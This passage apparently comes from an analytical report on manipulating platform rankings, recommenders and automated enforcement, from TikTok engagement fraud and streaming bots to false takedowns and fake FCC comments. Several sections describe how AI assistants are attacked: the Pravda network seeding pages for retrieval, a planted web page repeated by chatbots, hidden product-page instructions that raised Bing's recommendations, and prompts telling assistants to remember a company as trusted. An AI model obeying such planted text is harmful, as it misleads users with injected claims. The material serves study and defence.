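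Videos with his name as a hashtag drew over 73 million views in seven days. TikTok has about 8 million users in Romania, so that is about nine views per user if all the views came from inside the country. Only TikTok's internal records could show how many of the views resulted from fake engagement, how many from paid influencers and how many from people simply liking the videos.

Dan points to the speed of the rise, saying that a jump from 3 to 23 per cent in two weeks has never happened anywhere. The jump does show that something unusual happened, but speed alone cannot show that the popularity was fake, because a genuinely popular video also grows fast when a ranking system spreads it. The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the AUR candidate George Simion won about 41 per cent of its first-round vote. Voters evidently did want a candidate of this kind, which weakens the argument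 that TikTok's algorithm created the demand. The algorithm may still have determined which such candidate voters noticed in 2024.

There is therefore good evidence of the coordination and fake engagement, fair evidence of the undeclared payments, and poor evidence of an effect on the result. A court could still reasonably annul an election over illegal spending without proof that the spending decided it, and two of the court's three reasons did not require such proof.

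The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is investigating whether TikTok properly assessed (Article 34) and reduced (Article 35) the risks from coordinated manipulation of its recommendations and from paid political content, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the case was still running almost two years later and that the Commission was adding evidence from later elections. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* reports the Commission's spokesperson as saying that the Commission has no interest in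 who won the elections.

### How fake listeners get paid

Music streaming offers a clearer view of the distortion, because the signal feeds a formula that pays out money. Services such as Spotify and Apple Music set aside a share of their revenue each month and divide it among rights holders in proportion to their streams. If the pool is P, real listeners play R streams and bots play F, the bots' owner receives

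P × F / (R + F).

If a $1 million pool is divided among 100 million real streams, each stream earns one cent. If someone adds 1 million fake streams, the same pool is divided among 101 million, and the owner of the fakes gets $9,901 that would have gone to everyone else.

| Fake streams | Paid per stream | Taken from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 cents | $0 |
| 1 million | 0.990 cents | $9,901 |
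| 10 million | 0.909 cents | $90,909 |
| 50 million | 0.667 cents | $333,333 |

A musician with 100,000 real streams gets $990.10 instead of $1,000. Few people would notice the missing $9.90, and the musician has no way to know what the total would have been without the fake streams.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used bot accounts to collect streaming royalties from 2017 to 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) quotes an October 2017 email in which he laid out the calculation for himself. He had 1,040 bot accounts that could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 streams. At half a cent each, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would have earned about $95 a month, far more than the cost of a place on the family plans he typically bought. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts,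 which he registered under false names and paid for with debit cards obtained by deception.

Streaming services look for songs with suspicious numbers of plays, so Smith needed to spread his streams over many songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. If he had spread 661,440 daily streams over 10,000 songs, each would have had about 66 plays a day. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, and Smith released them under random names such as "Zygotic Washstands". AI helped him avoid fraud detection, and the payout formula worked as designed, paying for streams whether or not anyone liked the songs.

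In April 2023 Smith's songs had 81 million streams from family plans on YouTube Music. Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million on the same plans, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on 6 October a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit almost $8.1 million. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* reports that his lawyers asked for probation and argued that the harm to each artist was negligible. That may well be true, but it is also why a fraud like this can run for seven years without any victim noticing.

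### Fans who rearrange their playlists

Real people can also steer a music recommender, with much less effort than Smith's. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans who try to promote a little-known artist by adding one of the artist's songs to their existing playlists. The researchers used a model that a major streaming platform had made public. It learns from playlists which songs tend to go together and suggests songs to add.

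The fans choose carefully where in their playlists to put the song. One way is to place it right after a song from the long tail, the very large number of songs that few playlists contain. The model has little evidence about what should follow a rare song, so a few fans who all do this can dominate that evidence. The theory of algorithmic collective action predicts this advantage for rare patterns. The fans also benefit because a recommender shows only its top few suggestions, so a slightly higher score can take a song just below the cutoff from no recommendations to many.

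*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that reprints the paper, reports that a group controlling less than 0.01 per cent of the training data obtained up to 40 times as many recommendations for its song as other songs that appeared about equally often in that data. That share is fewer than 100 playlists in a training set of a million. Other songs kept most of their recommendations, and their losses were spread over many artists.

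This was a laboratory test, and a commercial service that combines several models and retrains them often might respond less. The fans are hard to classify as attackers because they are real people, with their own playlists, who want others to hear the song. But where they place the song gives a false signal about which songs belong together, and a record company could hire people to do the same thing.

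### Pages written for machines

An AI assistant that searches the web adds another ranking system between the reader and the evidence. It turns a question into search queries, retrieves a few pages and writes an answer from them, and the reader often sees only that answer. Someone who can get a page among those retrieved can influence the answer without tampering with the model, even if the model summarises the page accurately.

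The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of well over 100 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, yet its sites had very few human visitors. The group suggested that the articles were meant to be picked up by programs that collect text for AI models, and called the practice "LLM grooming". It inferred this from the network's behaviour, since the operators have not explained their purpose.

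The pages could reach an assistant through the text on which a company trains its next model, or through a search the assistant runs to answer a question. Search is faster, and assistants that use it usually show their sources, so outsiders can check for the pages. The sites can also gain standing when others cite them. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to the network on Wikipedia.

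### Two audits of the same network

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. In August 2025 Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and two co-authors reported a very different test result in the Harvard Misinformation Review.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
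| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Questions | 15 false claims the network had spread, each put in a neutral, a leading and a malicious way | Some on widely reported claims, others on very specific ones |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that cited the network | 12% | 8% |

Both teams found that chatbots sometimes retrieve these pages. Their results differ much less on how often chatbots cite the pages than on how often they repeat the claims. Alyukov and colleagues found that most answers citing the network warned that the claim was disputed or false.

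Differences in the questions explain part of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone who wanted help spreading the claim, and another third took the claim for granted. Such prompts test whether a chatbot will go along with a lie, which matters if the user is a propagandist, but they are less useful for measuring what an ordinary person learns by asking. NewsGuard also chose claims that the network was known to have spread, whereas Alyukov and colleagues mixed common and obscure topics. The chatbots and the rules for counting an answer as false differed as well, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

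The network may also not be responsible for the whole 33 per cent. About 150 of NewsGuard's answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network, so at least 90 or so of the false answers contained no such link. Some of these could reflect the network's influence on training data, but the network copies its stories from other outlets, and a chatbot could have picked them up there.

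Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network clustered in questions that mainstream outlets had hardly covered, such as claims about supposed NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns. They attribute this to data voids, topics with so few good sources that the chatbots find little else to cite. This explains well when planted pages work, but it does not show that planting them is harmless, because an attacker can look for a data void or create one by inventing an event that no honest outlet has had reason to discuss. Sparse data also explains why a single fake car could create a jam on an empty Texas highway.

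Both audits used models from 2025, which the companies have since replaced, and neither could compare answers with and without the planted pages. A small test in February 2026 came closer to that comparison. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not. Since nobody had written about the subject before, the false answers almost certainly came from his page.

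It was one joke on a topic nobody else had written about, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate. It does show that planting a page in a data void can be trivially easy, and that assistants differ in whether they treat its claims as true. A false claim about a subject with thousands of good sources would have to compete with them.

### Recommendations for sale

Companies have an obvious reason to plant text that makes AI assistants recommend their products. Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich tested this in 2024 on their own product web pages. They hid instructions in a page for any AI model reading it to prefer that product, then compared assistants' recommendations with and without the instructions. Microsoft's Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend their camera when the instructions were present. Similar attacks worked on the AI search engine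 Perplexity.

They also tested what happens when competing sellers all add hidden text. Each seller gains by adding it whatever the others do, but if all of them add it, the assistant's answers get worse and the sellers become less visible than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that sellers would not stop on their own, even once the hidden text no longer benefited them overall.

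Better models could learn to ignore hidden instructions on a web page. They are less help against a page with invented test results and customer ratings, just as they are against false headlines.

Some companies also try to influence users' AI assistants directly. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described buttons on company websites that offered to summarise the page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prepared prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count does not measure how often assistants followed the instruction or whether anyone bought something as a result.

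### What the platforms catch

Platforms report stopping large numbers of fake likes and followers. Between September and early December 2024, TikTok blocked nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania and removed another 7 million, so about one in seven of the fake likes it caught had counted before TikTok removed them. It also blocked 27 million fake follow requests and removed 11 million fake followers, so more than one in four of those it caught had counted. These figures do not include the fakes that TikTok missed.

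How early a platform removes fake engagement matters more than how much it removes, because deleting a fake like does not take back the views it has already brought. TikTok banned most of the 27,000 accounts after the vote they were meant to influence. Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules* (2024) describes how researchers reported suspicious pro-Georgescu accounts before the planned runoff and TikTok removed 41 of them. A week later the researchers found 48 more, some of which had gained thousands of followers within days. *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*, from the same organization, reports 323 suspect accounts for the rerun in May 2025.

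When a video is new, it would help if the system counted only reactions from people it had chosen to show the video to. In the example with 500 viewers, the 20 fake accounts would then have no effect, because the attacker sent them to the video. An attacker would need enough fake accounts for some to be chosen by chance. If 1 per cent of a platform's accounts belonged to the attacker, about 5 of the 500 viewers would be fake, and the video would still fall short of 10 per cent. However, the system would also ignore real fans who come looking for a video. Platforms seldom publish how they count early reactions, so outsiders cannot tell how many already do this.

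Music services can withhold payment after the fact, which gives them an advantage over a platform that ranks political videos. *Apple Music Has Flagged 2B Fraudulent Streams. Here's What I Actually See* (Pye, 2026) reports that Apple Music refused to pay for 2 billion fraudulent streams in 2025. Their value, estimated with a royalty calculator from the law firm Manatt Phelps & Phillips, was roughly $17 million. Apple Music also doubled its penalties, which now run from 10 to 50 per cent on top of the lost revenue. Deezer, a French service, classed 85 per cent of the streams on AI-generated songs as fraudulent. The companies supplied the figures for fraudulent streams themselves. Pye manages artists and writes as a critic of the industry.

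Spotify claims that its checks held Smith to about $60,000 of the $10 million in the indictment. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify* quotes the company as saying that it typically accounts for about half of all streams, and at that share Smith would have made about $5 million there. His low earnings suggest that detection can work very well. However, one service, which seems to have been Spotify, told his distributor in March 2019 that it suspected fraud, and he carried on elsewhere for another five years. Some of the fraud that Spotify appeared to prevent therefore moved to other services, which a shared list of suspects would have helped. Several companies have since formed an alliance against streaming fraud.

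Changing the payout formula could make fake streaming unprofitable even if the bots go undetected. If each subscriber's fee went only to the artists that subscriber played, a bot account that cost $3 a month could never return more than $3, however many songs it streamed. SoundCloud has paid some independent musicians on this basis since 2021. The change would not stop someone who hijacked real subscribers' accounts, because those subscribers' fees would go to the artists the hijacker's bots played. It would also shift money between honest artists, towards those whose fans listen to little else.

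Companies that run AI assistants can block them from retrieving sites such as the Pravda network's, but the sites are cheap to replace and their stories also appear at the outlets they copy. An assistant could instead treat 150 copies of a story as one source and tell the user when it has found only one source. This would have warned users about the hot-dog ranking, but it would also put a warning on much true information, such as a new café's opening hours when only its own website lists them.

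## False accusations that turn automated enforcement on innocent people

Sellers usually buy fake reviews to promote their own products, but they can also buy them for a competitor's products so that the marketplace suspects the competitor of faking reviews and punishes it. Any enforcement system that treats complaints, alerts or odd patterns as evidence of guilt is open to this kind of attack, because an attacker can produce them.

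Platforms automate enforcement because people could never look at every case. Google Search processed over five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 7,700 people working full-time for a year. Platforms instead act when a model's score for a case, or a count such as the number of complaints, crosses a threshold. A false accusation is a system-level attack because the penalty would be right if the evidence were true.

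### How wrong flags add up

Suppose 1 per cent of a platform's 100,000 accounts break the rules. Its system catches 90 per cent of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. That makes 900 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so only about 48 per cent of flags are correct. Although the system rarely misjudges an innocent account, most flags are wrong because there are 99 innocent accounts for every rule-breaker.

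If attackers get 500 more innocent accounts flagged, only 900 of the 2,390 flags, or 38 per cent, are correct. The platform could change its threshold, but the attackers would still get their 500 targets flagged at either the stricter or the looser threshold in the table. The stricter threshold catches 70 per cent of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of innocent accounts, and the looser one catches 97 per cent and wrongly flags 4 per cent.

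| Threshold | Rule-breakers missed | Innocent accounts flagged by mistake | Flags that are right, no attack | Flags that are right, 500 accounts framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 300 | 198 | 78% | 50% |
| Original | 100 | 990 | 48% | 38% |
| Looser | 30 | 3,960 | 20% | 18% |

The stricter threshold brings the share of correct flags back to roughly its level before the attack, but the platform now misses three times as many rule-breakers. It also doesn't protect the 500 targets, because an attacker who knows that the threshold has gone up can send more complaints. It does protect innocent accounts flagged by mistake, since the evidence against them is usually weak. The stricter threshold would help the targets too if the extra complaints cost more than the attacker was willing to spend.

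### Praise that gets a competitor banned

One morning in 2018, Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon, found that they had received 16 five-star reviews overnight. Many of the reviews seemed to describe a different scope. He reported them to Amazon, which removed most of them. Two weeks later Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews, closed his listings and froze his money. The Verge, a technology news site, reported this in an investigation that The Lowdown Blog's *Self-Dealing In the $175 Billion Amazon Marketplace* (2019) reproduces in part.

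Cynthia Stine, a consultant who helps suspended sellers, had seen the scheme before and called it a "dirty seller trick." It is not public whether a program or an employee decided to suspend Plansky. He could appeal by clicking a button in the suspension email, but it took him weeks to get his store back. Stine's clients want someone to hear them out, but she said they're "not going to talk to a human" at Amazon.

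A better detector of fake reviews would make this attack more reliable, because the reviews really are fake and the mistake is assuming that the seller bought them. If Amazon deleted fake reviews without punishing the seller, attackers would gain nothing by framing a rival. But sellers who buy reviews for themselves would then risk only the money they paid for them.

Other rules have had the same effect. According to the passage of the investigation quoted by Longreads, after hoverboards began exploding in 2016 and Amazon paid more attention to safety complaints, sellers bought each other's products, set them on fire and posted the photographs in reviews. Amazon also gave trademark owners a quick way to take down listings they accused of infringement, and some sellers used it against competitors too.

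Most of this evidence comes from sellers and their consultants, and nobody has publicly established who framed Plansky. EcomCrew's *How Fake Reviews Sabotage Amazon Sellers (And What to Do)* warns that rivals can still frame sellers, but a trade blog that advises sellers is weak evidence of how often this happens. In a case of alleged sabotage by other means, US prosecutors charged six people in 2020 with bribing Amazon staff, partly to attack competing sellers' accounts and listings.

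### Thousands of complaints about one person

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term mass reporting for people working together to report an account or post so that the platform wrongly removes it. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes the company's removal of a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Its members mostly used real and duplicate accounts and filed hundreds or even thousands of complaints against their targets.

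According to Meta's full report, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*, many members also used fake accounts to pose as their targets, then reported the genuine accounts as impostors. Vietnam's government responded that the accounts Meta had removed belonged to "anti-state" elements. In Bolivia, a network that Meta linked to the government and the ruling party combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023).

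Meta has not disclosed how many of these complaints it handled with software and how many reached a person. Instagram tells users that the number of reports does not determine whether it removes something. Many false reports could still get an innocent post removed, because each one is another chance for a mistake. If every report led to a separate check that wrongly upheld false reports 1 per cent of the time, 100 false reports would have a 63 per cent chance of removing the post, and 300 would have a 95 per cent chance.

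Those figures are too high for real checks, because reviewers who see the same post will often judge it the same way. A platform can also remove most of the advantage by treating all reports about a post as one case. Gleicher doesn't say how many of the Vietnamese activists lost their accounts or got them back, so it is unclear how well the campaign worked.

### Ninety-six notices in Bungie's name

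Platforms have more reason to act on copyright complaints than on ordinary reports. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a platform generally avoids liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about. A platform could therefore be sued for ignoring a genuine notice, but the harm from obeying a false one falls mostly on the user.

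In March 2022 YouTube removed a video that Nicholas Minor had posted eight years earlier about Bungie, the maker of Destiny 2, or its games. The takedown notice was genuine, but Minor thought it was fraudulent and could not get an explanation from YouTube. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Summary Judgment* (2024) describes how he then created email accounts, posed as a Bungie employee and sent YouTube 96 takedown requests, some of them against Bungie's own channel. He later said he had wanted to draw attention to the lack of transparency in the process.

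The timing made the false notices harder to spot. Techdirt's *Bungie Sues Does Over ‘Destiny’ DMCA Takedowns, Slams YouTube’s DMCA Process* reports that Bungie's copyright agent, CSC, had completed 41 genuine takedowns in the two weeks before the false notices began. Minor used Gmail addresses that imitated CSC's name. YouTube accepted the notices and gave the video makers copyright strikes, which can lead to a channel's closure.

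It is not publicly known whether a person read Minor's notices before YouTube acted on them. The videos did contain Bungie's material, so checking them would not have exposed the fraud, but checking the sender's address would have, since a company's copyright agent does not normally write from a free Gmail account.

Even Bungie struggled to get the decisions reversed. It complained of a "circular loop" of support messages, and Engadget's *Bungie lawsuit aims to unmask YouTube copyright claim abusers* reports that the company escaped this loop only when its global finance director emailed key people at Google. Google then closed the fraudulent accounts, cancelled the strikes and restored the videos. In an announcement quoted in PC Gamer's *Bungie says last week's Destiny 2 video takedowns were 'fraudulent'*, Bungie called the takedowns "an enforcement mistake by Google" and promised improvements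 to Google's process.

In March 2024 the court held Minor liable under section 512(f) of the DMCA, which allows victims to sue anyone who knowingly makes a false copyright claim. Minor then agreed to an $8.1 million judgment, or $150,000 for each of 54 works, according to TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* (2024). The amount may deter other impostors, but few victims could win a similar case. A legal commentary, *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, calls the requirement to prove what the sender knew "typically insurmountable", but Minor had confessed. Techdirt's *Bungie, YouTuber Settle Lawsuit Over Fraudulent DMCA Takedowns For YouTube Videos* (2024) notes that smaller victims often cannot afford to sue.

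### What YouTube's dispute figures can show

YouTube publishes how often its staff reject a removal request as a likely false claim of ownership. The figures below cover July to December 2023.

| Tool | Who can use it | Requests rejected as abuse | Removals the uploader formally contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Approved users | 0.96% | 1.8% |
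| Enterprise Webform | Approved users | 0.00% | 1.5% |

The abuse figures include only the false claims that YouTube caught. Minor's notices would have counted as ordinary removals when YouTube accepted them in 2022.

A much larger system, Content ID, compares uploaded videos with reference files supplied by approved rights holders. When it finds a match, it can automatically block the video or send its advertising revenue to the claimant. In 2025 it produced over 2.5 billion claims from 4,454 rights holders, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 0.51 per cent of them, or 12.8 million, and won 67 per cent of those disputes, so about 8.7 million claims failed.

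Neither percentage measures how many claims were false. An uploader wins if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days, so some valid claims probably fail. But many uploaders may not bother to dispute a wrong claim, or may fear a copyright strike if they lose. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that the number of wrong claims is probably higher than YouTube's figures suggest, because filters cannot properly allow for legal exceptions to copyright.

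One bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file, which led to claims against other channels using the same footage, including NASA's own. The software correctly matched the footage, but the news channel didn't own it. That was an accident, but fraudsters can exploit the same weakness for money. In 2023 a US court sentenced Jose Teran to nearly six years in prison for a scheme that falsely claimed the rights to more than 50,000 songs and collected over $20 million in royalties from YouTube.

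The claimant, not YouTube, decides both the first dispute and the appeal. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains that YouTube cannot determine who owns a work or has a licence. A fraudulent claimant can reject the first dispute without consequence. To reject an appeal, the claimant must file a formal copyright removal request. If the uploader contests that too, the claimant must start legal action to keep the video down, which few impostors would want to do. But to reach that stage, an uploader has to risk a strike and provide a postal address, which YouTube passes on to the claimant.

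### Red health codes in Zhengzhou

In China in 2022, a health code on a person's phone determined whether they could travel and enter public places. A green code let them through, and red was meant only for people infected with the coronavirus and their close contacts. That June, people whose savings were frozen at four rural banks in Henan province travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Several told Bloomberg that their codes turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station (Chang and Luo, 2022, *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*).

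The city's Communist Party disciplinary body found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Sixth Tone reports that 446 of them were already in the city. Two officials in the city's epidemic-control headquarters, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had made the decision without authorisation, and three others carried it out. Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* adds that some depositors had green codes when they arrived, and that these turned red after the depositors were identified.

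In the Henan case, people made the accusation and the enforcement was automated. Once a code was red, every scanner and guard who relied on it treated its owner as a health risk, which would have been right if the entry had been true. This was a documented attack by insiders. The officials could assign the codes themselves, without fooling a model or reaching a threshold, so checks on outside complaints would not have stopped them.

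A daily comparison of red codes with infection and contact records might have exposed the false ones, if someone outside the epidemic-control headquarters had run it. A rule requiring two departments to approve any manual change might also have exposed them. The case came to light because the depositors complained publicly.

All five officials were punished, and Global Times' *Changing people's health codes for reasons other than epidemic control forbidden* (2022) reports that the National Health Commission banned such changes on 24 June. Two weeks later some depositors' codes turned red again. Many turned green immediately after the depositors called the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). The quick corrections led to more speculation about why the codes had changed.

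### Making false reports costly

Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to penalise persistent false accusers. After warning anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices, a platform must stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. Platforms must judge each case individually, considering the number and share of the person's notices that were unfounded, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention.

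This is well suited to stopping a company that sends thousands of careless notices from one account. It is less suited to stopping organised mass reporting, because a thousand people can each file one false complaint without any of them filing frequently. An impostor can also open a new account after a suspension. The rule covers notices of illegal content and appeals against platforms' decisions, so it appears not to cover a false report that someone merely broke a platform's own rules.

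Platforms must publish how many suspensions they impose under Article 23, but that number doesn't measure how many false reports the threat of suspension prevented. There is no good public evidence yet that Article 23 has reduced false accusations.

### Trusting some reporters more than others

A platform can also give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports proved right. Suppose it acts against an account when the weights of the reports on it total at least 5. A reporter who has been right 90 per cent of the time counts for 0.9, and a newcomer for 0.1. Six reporters with that record are then enough, while an attacker using new accounts needs 50.

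YouTube's figures come closest to testing this idea. Its approved users had much lower rates of abuse than the public. But YouTube chose them partly because it expected them not to abuse the system, and people who intend to cheat will use the public form. Approval doesn't always prevent abuse either, since the Amazon sellers who misused their trademark tools had been approved to use them.

Real accounts with good records could also take part in a campaign, and attackers can prepare accounts in advance. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta believes their makers were probably storing them until they looked established. Meta found the accounts while investigating fraud and did not connect them to false reports, but a reputation system that relied on account age would rate them as trustworthy.

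### What a human reviewer can see

Suppose staff check every flag in the first example before the platform punishes anyone, and that they clear 90 per cent of the accounts flagged by mistake but also 10 per cent of the flagged rule-breakers. Without an attack, 810 of the remaining 909 flags are right, or 89 per cent. At five minutes per flag, checking all the flags takes about 158 hours.

Reviewing the 500 framed accounts adds 42 hours, and reviewers would probably do worse on them because a framed seller's page does contain fake reviews. If staff clear only 10 per cent of the framed accounts, 810 of the 1,359 remaining flags, or 60 per cent, are correct. That is still much better than the automated system's 38 per cent, but human review protects people much better from chance errors than from deliberate framing. To do better, reviewers would need evidence the attacker does not control, such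 as who paid for the reviews or whether the sender of a notice really works for the company.

People can also make mistakes. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13 per cent of claims made by people, compared with 0.54 per cent of those made automatically. People may have handled the harder cases, so the difference doesn't show that software judged better.

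A notice that explains the accusation lets the accused supply information that reviewers lack. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and offer an appeal that software does not decide alone. Users who lose can go to an independent, certified dispute body. These rights would help a framed seller only if the notice were specific enough to answer. An innocent seller can say little in response to "You manipulated reviews", but with a list of the suspect reviews could point out that they had already been reported.

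An appeal also takes time, and the accused loses money or misses an event while waiting. The platform can reduce that harm by starting with measures it can undo, such as hiding the disputed reviews and holding back part of the seller's earnings. It could then close the store only after examining the case. This would also reduce what an attacker could gain from a false accusation, but a seller who was cheating could keep trading for longer.

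## Mass submissions and hidden instructions aimed at public decisions

Government agencies, like online platforms, base some decisions on what strangers send them. Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it must usually publish a proposal and let anyone comment on it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to consider the relevant points in those comments, and a court can strike down the regulation if the agency ignored a comment that raised a significant issue.

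Public comments to an agency do not legally count as votes, so one engineer who finds an error in the agency's cost estimate should matter more than a thousand people who send the same letter. But officials notice a thousand letters, and a campaign can fake them. Doing so is a system-level attack because officials would be right to treat the letters as a sign of public feeling if the people named on them had really sent them.

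### What happens to a comment

An agency receives comments, removes duplicates, groups the rest by theme, summarises the themes and responds to the significant points. A dishonest campaign can distort each step.

A large volume of public comments can by itself delay a regulation. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warns in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) that this can happen when mass comments are badly managed. An opponent of the regulation may want only to delay it.

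Some agencies remove duplicates with software that groups identical or nearly identical comments, but rewording can defeat it. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a sentence with eight parts, each with three wordings taken from a real campaign. That gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, and a comment made of two such sentences has about 43 million. The CDO Council, a group of US federal data officers, has tested newer models that compare meaning and can catch paraphrases that older systems would miss.

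Suppose an agency receives 1,000 genuine comments on a clean-air rule, and a campaign adds 500 letters about cost.

| Main theme | Genuine comments only | With 500 identical letters, duplicates removed | With 500 reworded letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Cost | 30% | 30% | 53% |
| Strain on the grid | 20% | 20% | 13% |

The reworded letters make cost look like the public's main worry. A short summary may then leave out the grid altogether.

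A language model groups comments by meaning, so it can put all 500 letters under the topic of cost even if no two share a sentence. This helps if officials use the groups to see that the letters make one argument, but not if they only count the letters. Summaries are harder to check. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that the models write fluently whether or not they have left something out, and can answer the same question differently at different times. An agency may have to read all the comments to verify a summary, which is the work it wanted to avoid.

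An attacker could also exploit the agency's duty to respond in two ways, both still theoretical. A campaign could submit hundreds of different plausible objections, each of which needs an answer. Or it could bury a genuine objection under so much material that the agency misses it, which would give opponents grounds to challenge the regulation in court.

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. It received 22 million comments. New York Attorney General Letitia James concluded in 2021 that about 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

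| Source | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms hired for Broadband for America, an industry group | 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The industry group paid $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but nearly all of them made up responses and attached real people's names and details. Law&Crime, a legal news site, reports that one comment used the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. It also quotes James's finding that the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

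James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that six marketing firms settled for a total of about $5 million, including $615,000 from the last three to settle. The total is more than the campaign cost, though the settlements also covered some of the firms' other campaigns. One of the six had supplied about 900,000 fabricated comments to two federal environmental and energy agencies.

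The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two. As with the fake accounts in Romania's election, investigators proved the fraud but not that it changed the result. The chairman had proposed the repeal before any of the comments arrived, and the industry group wanted to give him support he could cite.

The docket also shows how hard it is to judge fakes from the comments alone. In 2019, Weiss described the fakes as lopsidedly in favour of repeal and estimated that about 5 million comments in total supported net neutrality. James later found 9.3 million fake comments supporting it.

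### A thousand comments from one program

The fake net neutrality comments mostly used stock phrases. Weiss wanted to know whether an agency could cope with fakes that shared no template. He took the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it further on earlier public comments. His target was a federal consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

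Over four days in October 2019, Weiss's program submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 in the docket. Weiss stopped once he had passed half, and then withdrew them. He also trained 108 people recruited online on easier examples, then asked them to tell the program's comments from the others in a selection. They were right 49.63 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

This demonstration, which Schneier recounts in his Belfer Center essay, was run on a live system. It showed that the website would accept the comments, but not that officials would have acted on them. The 108 people judged only the text, whereas an agency can also look at when and from where comments arrive. Today's models write far better than GPT-2, so an agency that relies on reading the text would now find it harder to detect generated comments.

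Detecting machine-written text may be the wrong goal, because some people use AI to describe their real experiences and a paid human can invent false ones. Weiss's program generated arguments that the plan would reduce coverage and add to administrative work, and these were as good or bad as they would have been from a person. The false parts were the invented people and the "personal experience" that some comments described.

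### The gas-heater vote in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject a proposal to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The proposal had drawn more than 20,000 emails in opposition, while most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments.

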